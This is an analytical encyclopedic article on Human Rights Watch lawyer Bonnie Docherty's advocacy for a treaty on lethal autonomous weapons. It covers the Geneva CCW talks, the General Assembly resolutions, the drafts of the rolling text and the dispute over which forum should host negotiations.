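# Bonnie Docherty's advocacy for a treaty on autonomous weapons at the United Nations

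## Docherty's role and the two United Nations forums

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", while United Nations documents call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, has argued since 2014 for a treaty on these weapons at UN meetings in Geneva and New York. In Geneva the parties to an existing arms treaty decide by consensus, while in New York the UN General Assembly votes, and much of the dispute over a new treaty concerns that difference.

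Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, define autonomous weapons in almost the same way, as weapons that can select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Target selection distinguishes them from armed drones flown by remote control, where a soldier looks at a screen and decides what to attack. A soldier who launches an autonomous weapon may choose the area and the type of target, but the weapon's sensors and software determine which particular object or person it hits. Docherty made the same distinction in an interview with the Harvard Gazette, *Fighting for disarmament*. She added that such weapons "don't exist yet", which is no longer true. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack two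 years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets.

States have had more trouble defining autonomous weapons than campaigners have. Wareham (2014) writes in *Report on Activities* that most delegations at the first Geneva meeting on the subject, in May 2014, thought it too early to agree on a definition. The United States objected to the idea that weapons make decisions at all, arguing that people set the criteria and the machine matches what it senses against them.

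### Docherty and the campaign

Docherty is the senior arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, in the division that covers crises, conflict and weapons. She also teaches law at Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic and directs its Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative. Clinic students join her in field research and help write papers for diplomats.

Docherty began as a journalist, working for three years at a local newspaper outside Boston and spending ten days with peacekeepers in Bosnia in 1998. She then went to Harvard Law School and took a job at Human Rights Watch, which by chance started on 12 September 2001. Six months later she was in Afghanistan investigating cluster munitions, which are bombs or rockets that scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives over an area the size of a football field. Many of these explosives fail to go off on landing and lie on the ground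 like landmines. She later documented the use of cluster munitions in Iraq, Lebanon and Georgia. She told the Harvard Gazette that the case she remembered most was in Halta, Lebanon, in 2006. She and two students arrived two hours after one of the small explosives had killed a 12-year-old boy, who had picked it up to throw at his brother in a game.

That research contributed to a campaign that led to 15 months of negotiations and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. According to her Human Rights Watch staff biography, *Bonnie Docherty*, she gave legal advice to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons during the 2017 negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty. She was also closely involved in negotiating the 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which is not a treaty.

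Docherty could interview victims, witnesses and officers about cluster munitions, but in 2012 the autonomous weapons she was warning about mostly did not exist yet, so the case against them had to rest on legal and moral argument. Blanchard and Goussac suggest that this somewhat weakened the early warnings, since the autonomous systems of the time had caused little public outrage and states responded with little urgency.

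Human Rights Watch and six other non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012. A month later, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, the first major civil society report on autonomous weapons. The campaign launched publicly in April 2013. Wareham (2013) spoke for 44 organisations in 22 countries in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement by Mary Wareham, HRW*. By 2024, when Human Rights Watch sent its views to the UN secretary-general, the coalition had grown to more than 270 members in 70 countries.

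Mary Wareham, also of Human Rights Watch, coordinated the campaign from 2012 to 2021 and delivered most of its joint statements. She gave the first and last of them at the May 2014 meeting and was still speaking for the coalition four years later, as Wareham (2018), *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, shows. Docherty worked mainly on the law. Human Rights Watch lists under her name reports on the lack of accountability for killer robots (2015), on their dangers (2016) and on the moral and legal case for a ban (2018). Just Security's *Bonnie Docherty*, a contributor's biography, credits her publications with shaping civil society's arguments for a treaty. Such biographies tend to flatter their subjects, but the volume of work gives the claim some support. By 2024 Human Rights Watch had published more than two dozen reports on the subject, most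 of them with the clinic.

In Geneva, Docherty usually spoke for Human Rights Watch. At one of the early expert meetings, she gave its statement on areas of international law beyond the law of armed conflict (Docherty, *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Informal Meeting of Experts*). Its arms director, Goose, also spoke for the organization at the annual meeting of November 2014, asking for parallel negotiations on autonomous and incendiary weapons (Goose, 2014, *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Incendiary Weapons, CCW Annual Meeting*). Campaign statements, unsigned Human Rights Watch papers and Docherty's speeches often make the same demands, but only the speeches are evidence of what she herself said.

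### What an observer may do

Human Rights Watch and the campaign attend the Geneva meetings as observers. Acheson (2026) explains in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that international organisations and states that have not joined the treaty also attend as observers.

Observers can take an active part in meetings. In May 2014 the campaign sent 40 people and had a seat in the room and, for the first time, its own nameplate. Its members made statements in the plenary, asked questions, handed out papers and met diplomats throughout the week. They also ran four side events, each attended by more than 100 delegates. Docherty and two of her students took notes on the proceedings, which Wareham used for the campaign's published record. On the last day, 14 of the 26 states that spoke acknowledged civil society's contribution.

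Only the states that have joined the treaty, its high contracting parties, make decisions. Observers cannot vote or block a consensus, so they have to persuade a government to object or make proposals on their behalf. The parties can also talk without observers. In 2024 the chair of the talks held separate informal consultations for parties and for observers, and Human Rights Watch complained about this.

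### The Geneva talks since 2013

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1981 is a framework treaty that applies two general rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, to particular weapons. One rule prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and the other prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The treaty's protocols set specific bans and limits on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The protocol on lasers mattered most to the campaign because, in 1995, it banned a weapon before anyone had deployed it. Docherty already knew the treaty's weaknesses from her work on incendiary weapons, whose protocol she described to the Harvard Gazette as "rather weak".

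The UN's human rights bodies took up autonomous weapons before the CCW did. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" to the Human Rights Council. Twenty states responded, and several, including Brazil, France and the United States, wanted the CCW to deal with the subject. On 15 November 2013 the CCW's parties, which numbered 117 according to Just Security, agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts in May 2014.

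Representatives of 86 governments attended. The parties had called the meeting only to "discuss the questions" that the technology raised, and the French chair wrote the report on his own responsibility, so no state had to endorse it. Two more informal meetings followed, in 2015 and 2016. The parties allowed participants in the 2016 meeting to agree on recommendations, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page for that meeting.

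After the informal talks, the parties created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has held the formal talks ever since. They created it in December 2016 at the treaty's Fifth Review Conference, a meeting normally held every five years. The group first met in 2017, for five days, according to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*. Accounts that date the GGE from 2013 confuse its creation with the decision to hold informal talks. Docherty distinguished the two phases in her 2023 *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting*, saying that states had been discussing the issue "informally and then formally" for close to a decade. Despite its name, the group is open to every party to the treaty, and other states and non-governmental organisations may attend.

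The GGE produced little in its early years. By 2019 it had produced 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles did not settle whether states should write a treaty, issue a declaration or only clarify existing law. In 2021 the group met for 20 days and adopted no substantive report.

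In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), it was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegates could therefore draft rules on what to prohibit and what to regulate without first settling whether those rules would be binding. This fell short of a negotiating mandate, which is a decision to start bargaining over an actual agreement. The group had ten days of meetings a year and was to report to the Seventh Review Conference. From 2024 it worked through successive drafts, known as the rolling text, by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. According to a United Nations transcript, he later told the conference's preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold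 a machine accountable’* that the Review Conference met that November and extended the talks to 2028 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### Consensus in Geneva, votes in New York

The General Assembly took up autonomous weapons later. In 2022, Austria and some 70 states made a joint statement in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In December 2023, the Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241, its first on the subject.

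All 193 UN members sit in the Assembly. The CCW had 128 parties in 2026, which leaves more than 60 UN members with no say in its decisions. One of them is Egypt, which was among the five states that explicitly called for a ban at the 2014 meeting. In November 2025 it was still attending as a state that had signed the CCW but not joined it.

The decision rules differ more sharply. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision, though not every party has to be in favour. At the annual meeting in November 2024, for example, the parties had to confirm their rules of procedure, which is normally a formality. Russia said it would agree only if non-governmental observers were limited to one informal statement each, after states had finished their own discussion. Austria, Germany, the United States and others refused. After hours of closed talks, the parties still had not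 confirmed the rules, and they spent the remaining days in an informal discussion. This account comes from Varella (2024), *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, written for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament project whose parent organisation belongs to the campaign. Its tone is hostile to Russia, but it quotes the Russian condition at length.

In the General Assembly, other states can outvote one that objects. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the members voting, and those on important questions need two-thirds. The Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 even though Russia voted against it.

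Meetings in Geneva can still produce results after a procedural objection. Russia had also objected to observers in November 2023, and that meeting went informal too, but it produced the GGE's three-year mandate. The talks were secret, and the resulting text was weak in the view of Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. In 2025 the parties avoided a repeat by cutting their three-day annual meeting to one day of administrative business. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025).

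The Assembly can also discuss a wider range of issues than the GGE, which concentrates on humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. Delegates in New York have also discussed human rights law, the danger that fast-acting weapons could escalate a crisis, and the spread of the technology to new users. Human rights law matters to Docherty and her allies because it also covers policing, where Human Rights Watch expects governments to use these weapons too. The two forums' subjects overlap somewhat, since states raised the right to life and human dignity in Geneva in 2014.

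The Assembly has less of an advantage in legal effect. Resolutions such as 78/241 are recommendations and do not bind even the states that vote for them. A new CCW protocol would bind the states that accepted it, but the GGE's reports and draft elements are not binding. The Assembly can also set up negotiations on a separate treaty, as it did for the 2017 nuclear weapons ban, and such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

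The best argument for tolerating decisions by consensus is that the CCW's talks include the main military powers, and a text those powers had accepted would be worth more than one they had voted against. At the November 2024 meeting, Brazil called the presence of all the major players an advantage of the GGE, but said this should not become an excuse for "indefinite delays".

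## What she asked the treaty to say

Docherty's idea of the treaty changed between 2014 and 2026, though her legal arguments barely did. At the first Geneva meeting, in May 2014, she asked states for an "absolute and preemptive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. In September 2026 she urged them to adopt a draft that banned far less, and she was willing to leave one of her main demands for later.

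### The 2014 case for a complete ban

Docherty began with accountability. If someone deliberately builds or uses a robot to commit a war crime, a court can presumably convict that person. She worried more about a robot that unexpectedly does something unlawful, and she went through everyone a victim might try to hold responsible.

Punishing the machine is pointless, since it cannot suffer, and its commander is hard to convict. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. But a commander cannot foresee an unexpected act, and cannot punish a robot afterwards. Victims could in theory sue the programmer or the manufacturer. In the United States, however, defence contractors generally have immunity for harm their products cause, and few victims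 of war have the money or access to bring a case. Without criminal or civil consequences, Docherty argued, the law would lose its power to deter, and families would never see anyone held responsible for what had happened to them.

This argument works best for a failure that nobody could have foreseen. If a commander sends out a weapon knowing that it behaves erratically, a prosecutor might call that reckless. Docherty also left out the responsibility of states, which does not depend on finding a guilty individual. Under the GGE's later drafts, states and individuals both remain responsible, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". But a court would still need proof of fault, which Docherty thought would be missing.

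Her second argument came from human rights law, which also governs policing. The right to life permits killing only when force is necessary to protect human life, is a last resort, and is proportionate to the threat. Applying these conditions requires judgement about the particular situation. A police officer facing a frightened man with a knife, for example, has to decide whether the man is about to attack and whether talking might still work. Docherty thought robots were unlikely to acquire that kind of judgement, or the ability to identify with another person that often informs it. She added that the accountability gap would violate the right to a remedy, and that a machine that cannot grasp the value of human life should not decide to kill someone.

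The three-part test fits policing much better than battle. In war, soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, so "last resort" does not constrain most attacks. The argument from dignity covers both settings and would hold even if the machine never made a mistake. But an artillery shell does not grasp the value of life either, so Docherty needs the further premise that the machine makes the decision, not the person who launched it. The United States disputed that premise at the same 2014 meeting.

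### Two bans and a set of rules

Docherty's 2018 report still argued for a ban. By January 2024, she was describing a three-part treaty in The Harvard Gazette's *Human rights specialist lays out legal, ethical problems of military weapons systems*. She wanted it to ban systems that lack meaningful human control, ban systems that target people, and regulate all other autonomous weapons by confining them to a certain area or period of time. Diplomats call this combination of bans and regulations the two-tier approach.

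The change is probably smaller than it looks. In 2014 Docherty was talking about "fully autonomous weapons", and the ban on systems without meaningful human control covers largely the same weapons. States later discussed a wider class, which can include a defensive system that shoots down missiles over one base while its operators watch. Regulation lets a treaty cover such systems without banning them.

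Docherty gave two reasons for the ban on targeting people. Letting machines kill would "boil down humans to numerical values", and the software might discriminate, by design or by accident, on the basis of race, gender or disability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues for the same ban on more practical grounds in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killing, since the law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. Its proposed wording would prohibit any system triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The ICRC's argument, unlike Docherty's, would weaken if sensors could reliably recognise surrender.

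Several governments reject the need for any new prohibition. Israel told the GGE on 1 September 2026 that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Russia went further about a week later, at the preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Russian delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons have big advantages under humanitarian law.

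Docherty agrees that humanitarian law applies, but argues that it requires judgements machines cannot make, above all the proportionality test, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. She told the Gazette that nobody can program a machine for the infinite number of situations on a battlefield. This argument was stronger when programmers wrote out the rules one by one. Systems that learn from examples can respond to situations nobody listed in advance, although this does not make their responses lawful or trustworthy.

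A stronger reply is that governments disagree about what existing law requires. Israel denied that humanitarian law requires a human determination for each use of a weapon, while the ICRC said it already requires people to control a weapon's effects in each specific attack. A treaty could settle that disagreement, but not whether Russia is right about the weapons' advantages. If an autonomous weapon spared more civilians than soldiers do, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths, but none of these statements contains evidence on whether autonomous weapons spare more civilians.

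Blanchard, who takes the dangers seriously, makes a different criticism in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, arguing that a "ban or bust" debate hides the options between a binding treaty and nothing, such as political declarations or guidance on how existing law applies. The debate may also hide agreement among states. Blanchard does not name Docherty, whose two-tier plan is not all or nothing about the weapons themselves. But the criticism does apply to her position on legal form, since she called a binding treaty "the only answer" and wanted obligations rather than recommendations. She had worked on a non-binding declaration on explosive weapons in 2022, though, so she presumably sees some value in such documents. She has a good case that a declaration would be weaker than a treaty, but that does not show it would be a bad first step.

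### Her comments on the rolling text

By February 2025, Docherty had a draft to criticise, In den Bosch's rolling text. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement to consultation by the Chair of the Convention on Conventional Weapon*, she welcomed the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations but asked for several changes.

She wanted to delete the word "lethal", which humanitarian law does not use and which is unclear in scope. A government could argue that a treaty on lethal weapons does not cover a system that only wounds people or wrecks vehicles. She also feared that the phrase "an integrated combination" of weapons and components would cover only systems built into one machine. In den Bosch partly met both points in the 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It keeps "lethal" but still covers systems that only injure people or damage objects. It now calls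 the combination "functionally integrated", which seems to cover parts that work together from different places.

The chair had also brought back the word "identify", so a weapon now had to identify, select and engage a target to meet the definition. In its January 2026 comments, Human Rights Watch still wanted "lethal" removed and worried that "identify" might narrow the definition again.

Docherty wanted the prohibitions to cover development as well as use. She argued that once a weapon exists, it can spread, and even normally responsible armed forces may use it. The December draft partly did this. States were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that could not comply with humanitarian law, though they could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. Acheson reports that some observers at the January consultation called this exception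 a loophole. In den Bosch replied that he had taken it from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which Docherty's research had helped bring about.

Docherty objected to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control because, she said, the adjective applies only in certain situations and so leaves gaps. She argued that existing law already allows for context and that "meaningful" would apply everywhere. "Meaningful" is not obviously clearer, since both words leave the hard cases to be decided later. By January 2026 Human Rights Watch had become less concerned about the term and cared more about how the text described control. By September "context-appropriate" had been removed from the disputed sentence, but "meaningful" had not been adopted, and a separate paragraph dealt with context.

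A more serious complaint in the January comments is that the draft required states to ensure human control but did not ban systems that make such control impossible. A government could therefore build such a weapon and promise to use it carefully. Human Rights Watch wanted an explicit ban on these systems, as well as the missing ban on systems that target people, because most of the draft's prohibitions only repeated existing law.

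It also asked In den Bosch to restore a passage requiring that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. People cannot usefully control a weapon if they do not know what it will do. The requirement returned in the July 2026 draft but was later removed.

Docherty still disagreed with the drafts most about human rights law and policing. In February 2025 she pointed out that the text mostly dealt with humanitarian law and only occasionally mentioned international law in general. Three months later Human Rights Watch said that a treaty should prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons "under any circumstances", including in law enforcement. The ICRC agrees that police use of autonomous weapons against people would probably violate human rights law. But several delegations thought the draft was about armed conflict,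 and Israel objected that a broader reference would bring in obligations from other bodies of law.

### When a person has to be in control

In den Bosch asked in 2025 whether a person must control the weapon directly or whether indirect control could be enough, including control before the weapon selects a target. Human Rights Watch answered in the same May 2025 statement. The speaker described having documented cluster munitions in many conflict zones, which fits Docherty's career.

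Human Rights Watch accepted that absolute human control is unnecessary. It then considered two forms of control from the chair's background paper. A kill switch, which lets an operator stop the weapon, is only as useful as the time the operator has to react, and two seconds' warning may allow no control at all. The usefulness of pre-set parameters, such as a permitted area or type of target, depends on their quality and how long ago someone set them. Human Rights Watch concluded that people must exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before".

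Timing matters to the proportionality test because whoever sets the parameters in the morning cannot know who will be standing next to the target in the afternoon. The target's legal status can also change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon launched at the bus while it was a lawful target could reach it after the soldiers had left. For this reason the ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

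Other governments put the decisive human judgement earlier. Israel argued that people can exercise it when they design the weapon, set its operating limits, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, too fast for an operator to intervene meaningfully. Finland noted that every weapon has a point of no return, and that an autonomous system might be able to abort an attack after a human no longer can.

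Norway had the best answer to this. It asked that whenever the law requires a judgement, people should be able to apply that judgement to the weapon, including when circumstances change, but it did not ask for constant direct control. Pakistan warned that under the chair's wording, a state could satisfy the rule by deciding in good faith, before launch, that an attack would be lawful, whatever the weapon then did.

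The Human Rights Watch test works well for a drone that circles for hours searching for a target. How it applies to Singapore's example is much less clear. If the "attack" begins when an officer switches on a missile defence system for a few minutes, the officer's judgement may come in time, but it cannot if each interception is a separate attack. The May 2025 statement does not specify which reading applies, or how long before an attack is too long. The limits on time and area that Docherty supports would reduce the problem, but the draft contained no figures for either.

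Supporters of a context-based standard also argue that autonomous weapons could be safe away from civilians. Docherty replied that defenders of cluster munitions had often said armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but once states had them, they used them repeatedly in cities and towns. She argued that the amount of human control should therefore determine where a weapon may operate, not the other way round.

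The history of cluster munitions is good evidence that armies use weapons outside the settings their defenders first imagined. But if states will ignore limits on where they can use a weapon once they own it, the same worry applies to the regulated tier of Docherty's treaty, which relies on limits of that kind. Making the limits binding and enforcing them would help, but the cluster munitions example cannot show that this would be enough.

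### What survived in September 2026

Docherty spoke for Human Rights Watch again on 1 September 2026, at the start of the GGE's last week. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), she asked states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. She still wanted references to human rights law and a ban on systems that target people, but said these "can wait for negotiations". The aim that week was to keep what the draft already contained.

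The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, but the official date is 4 September because In den Bosch had stopped the clock on Friday evening. The table compares Docherty's requests with the result, as Human Rights Watch and In den Bosch described it afterwards.

| Docherty's position on 1 September | Adopted report |
|---|---|
| Keep the requirement of human judgement and control | Kept |
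| Attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control" | Refused: "control and human judgment" |
| Keep the human assessment of legal and ethical considerations | Reference to ethics cut |
| Keep "applicable international law, in particular IHL" | Narrowed |
| Keep "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable" | Cut |
| Keep measures on accountability | Kept |
| Ban systems that target people, in later negotiations | No ban |

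States disagreed about the change in word order in the second row. Israel favoured it because "human judgment and control", as a single phrase, could suggest continuous human supervision. Pakistan objected that "control" on its own might allow a machine to control itself. Docherty kept the principle, but Türkiye, which accepted it, put on record on the last day its view that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, according to the United Nations transcript.

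The two accounts differ on which law the report covers. Human Rights Watch says the final version refers only to humanitarian law. In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that it requires compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", wording the United States had proposed. His account is more likely to be accurate, because he had already aligned the text with the CCW's preamble on 3 September. Norway understood the American wording to include human rights law wherever that law applies in war. On either account, the report excludes policing outside armed conflict.

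The definition is fairly broad. Before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not accepted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. It covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a category, such as tanks, but apparently not one that attacks a particular formation that personnel have already picked out.

Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for the cuts, which also removed references to design and development. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. According to the Post, the Russian and US delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, after the organisers had switched off the cameras and asked civil society observers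 to leave. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", the provision on ethics, and a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack. Austria complained to the preparatory committee of changes "brought to the table by a few delegations at last minute".

That evidence is enough to hold Russia and the United States mainly, though not solely, responsible for the final cuts. On 1 September Israel had asked in open session to remove the wording on ethics from the paragraph about the chain of command. In den Bosch himself deleted the paragraph on manufacturing and transfers on 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and he thought that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but did not block the text over it. In den Bosch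 said that the paragraph might return in future negotiations. Docherty had also left the ban on weapons that target people to future negotiations.

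## Where to negotiate: Geneva or the General Assembly

Docherty could leave some demands for later only if negotiations began, and for years she doubted that they would begin in Geneva, where the CCW's parties meet and decide by consensus. From early 2022 until at least April 2025, she wanted states to write the treaty in a forum that decides by vote, but in January 2026 she asked the CCW's parties to start negotiating it.

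### Giving up on the CCW

Because of the pandemic, Docherty followed the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 online for two and a half weeks and lobbied diplomats by text message and Zoom, as Foote and Docherty recount in an interview for the Harvard clinic. Most parties wanted a binding agreement, but Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one, and the conference only told the GGE to consider proposals and work out "possible measures". Russia also refused to put incendiary weapons, Docherty's other subject, on the next year's agenda. She concluded that the CCW "is not the right forum to make progress", and that a few states should now lead a process elsewhere.

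The 2022 meetings gave her more evidence. In March, Russia would not adopt the GGE's agenda because its delegates could not travel to Geneva after the invasion of Ukraine. The dispute took up two of the five days, and the group spent the other three in informal closed sessions. In July, the parties could not agree on whether to meet for ten days or twenty in 2023.

These episodes appear in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which Docherty wrote and edited with the help of seven clinic students. She argued that successful treaty processes have four features, all of them missing from the CCW:

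- **A common purpose.** States commit at the outset to writing a treaty, so they do not spend the talks arguing about whether to have one.
- **Voting.** A majority can settle questions of both procedure and substance.
- **A deadline.** Participants set a date for finishing and keep to it.
- **Inclusivity.** States from every region take part, along with UN agencies and non-governmental organisations.

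States could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), either in an independent process outside the UN or through the General Assembly. Some CCW parties had privately worried that moving the talks would look like bad faith. Docherty replied that the goal mattered more than the forum, and that work outside the CCW need not stop work inside it. She also pointed to the 2019 principles of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which call the CCW "an appropriate framework" and so do not rule out others.

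Docherty was less patient with the voluntary measures under discussion in Geneva. A group of six states led by the United States had proposed principles and best practices, and the United Kingdom wanted a manual on existing law. She accepted that such documents might standardise what armies do, but thought they would also legitimise any autonomous weapon that stayed within the guidelines.

### The mine, cluster munitions and nuclear precedents

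Docherty took her four features from three treaties. In each case, states had grown frustrated with a forum that worked by consensus.

| | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum that had failed | CCW | CCW | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Who launched the new process | Canada | Norway | General Assembly |
| Launch to adoption | 11 months | 15 months | 7 months |
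| Vote on the final text | None needed | None needed | One against, one abstention |
| Powers that stayed out of the talks | China, Russia | China, Russia, United States | All nuclear-armed states |

The cluster munitions talks show how such a process works. In 2006 the CCW's Third Review Conference declined to negotiate on the weapons, and on its last day Norway announced that it would hold talks elsewhere. At a conference in Oslo the following February, 46 states promised a treaty by the end of 2008. A small core group wrote the drafts and revised them after each conference. It avoided the UN habit of keeping every rival wording in square brackets, which tends to prolong arguments. Only states that had endorsed a declaration committing them to negotiate from the draft could take full part in the last round, in Dublin. There, 107 of them adopted the convention.

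The rules in Dublin allowed a two-thirds vote on matters of substance, but no state needed to call one. Docherty argued that the possibility of a vote had pushed states to compromise. That may be true, but the entry condition probably did at least as much, since the governments most likely to object had stayed away or could only observe. The nuclear ban is better evidence for allowing votes, because the Netherlands alone could have blocked it under a consensus rule.

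Docherty herself named one difference between these cases and autonomous weapons. Landmines and cluster munitions had been in use for years before states banned them, and campaigners could show the injuries. She told The Harvard Gazette that documented harm "is a factor that moves people to action". Norway acted within months of Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in Lebanon, which left many of them unexploded. Autonomous weapons have now killed people, as in the swarm attack near Bakhmut, but the known dead there were combatants, and campaigners have no record of civilian casualties comparable to the one they had for cluster munitions.

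Docherty cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning a weapon before it causes harm, though she noted that autonomous weapons are a much broader category. This precedent complicates her argument about the forum, because the laser ban is a CCW protocol that states adopted by consensus. The three processes she wanted states to copy all dealt with weapons that armies had already used.

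Docherty's reply to doubts about legitimacy is also only half convincing. She wrote that treaties made outside the UN are as widely accepted as the CCW, or more so. In late 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties, compared with the CCW's 126, but the Convention on Cluster Munitions had only 110. Although both treaties were negotiated outside the UN, UN agencies still help run them and the secretary-general is their depositary.

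### Resolution 78/241

In May 2023 Docherty put her case to the GGE. At least 90 states had by then expressed support for a binding instrument, and she urged them not to let the forum "dictate the form of their response". The GGE works by consensus, so governments that want only voluntary measures can block anything stronger. She argued that states that wanted a treaty should therefore choose a forum able to produce one.

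Austria led the group of states that took the subject to the General Assembly that autumn. Their resolution, 78/241, asked the secretary-general to collect views from governments, international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and to report back. The views were to cover "ways to address the challenges and concerns raised" by autonomous weapons from humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives, and the role of people in the use of force. The resolution did not open negotiations or set a date for them.

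The First Committee approved the draft in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Support had not necessarily fallen by December, since ten fewer states took part in that vote.

Docherty's documented part in this is small. She attended some of the UN meetings, according to The Harvard Gazette, and had been publicly arguing for a new forum for almost two years. Her statements and interviews don't show that she drafted the resolution or won votes for it.

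In her January 2024 Gazette interview, Docherty called the resolution a small but crucial step because it moved the centre of the discussion from the CCW to the General Assembly. She hoped it would be a "game-shifter" and was optimistic that states would adopt a treaty within a few years.

That was premature, because in the same month as the First Committee's vote, the CCW's parties gave the GGE three years to draft the elements of an instrument. The drafting therefore stayed in Geneva, and the General Assembly got a survey of opinion.

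### The consultations in New York

In its May 2024 reply to the secretary-general's survey, which does not carry Docherty's name, Human Rights Watch was even more definite than she had been. It wrote that the CCW "has run its course" and that negotiating a new instrument there was "impossible". It wanted like-minded states to write a treaty elsewhere and thought they could do so in 15 months or less.

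In his report that August, the secretary-general repeated his call for states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The next resolution, 79/62, did not start negotiations either. The Assembly adopted it on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The resolution provided for two days of informal consultations in New York, open to every UN member and to civil society. But according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the consultations were to take place "in full complementarity with" the GGE in Geneva and to support its mandate.

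Officials from 96 countries, including at least two dozen outside the CCW, attended the meeting on 12 and 13 May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025). Docherty gave the organisation's statement on legal considerations on the first day, and Wareham gave its statements on humanitarian and ethical questions. Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) also announced that Docherty would present a new report at a lunchtime event organised by Austria and the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

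Docherty was the lead author of that report, Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). It revisited the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity, which she had covered in 2014, and added three subjects.

Autonomous weapons could threaten peaceful assembly. Police may use force to disperse a crowd only in exceptional cases, and a machine would have difficulty distinguishing a violent protester from a peaceful one. The weapons could also suppress a protest without firing, because people might stay at home if they knew that such machines could be there.

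Docherty had already cited discrimination as a reason to ban weapons that target people. She added that an operator who cannot see why the system picked a target would have difficulty catching a biased choice. She also argued that these weapons threaten privacy before anyone uses them, because developing and training them would probably require mass surveillance.

The privacy argument is the narrowest of the three. It applies to systems that have to recognise people, but a developer could train a weapon to find radars or warships without collecting anyone's personal data. The argument about protests is much broader because it covers any armed machine that a government might send into a crowd. It also shows why Docherty cared where states negotiated. In an article for Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025), published five days before the consultations, she wrote that the broader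 mandate in New York would let states examine human rights in more detail than they had in Geneva.

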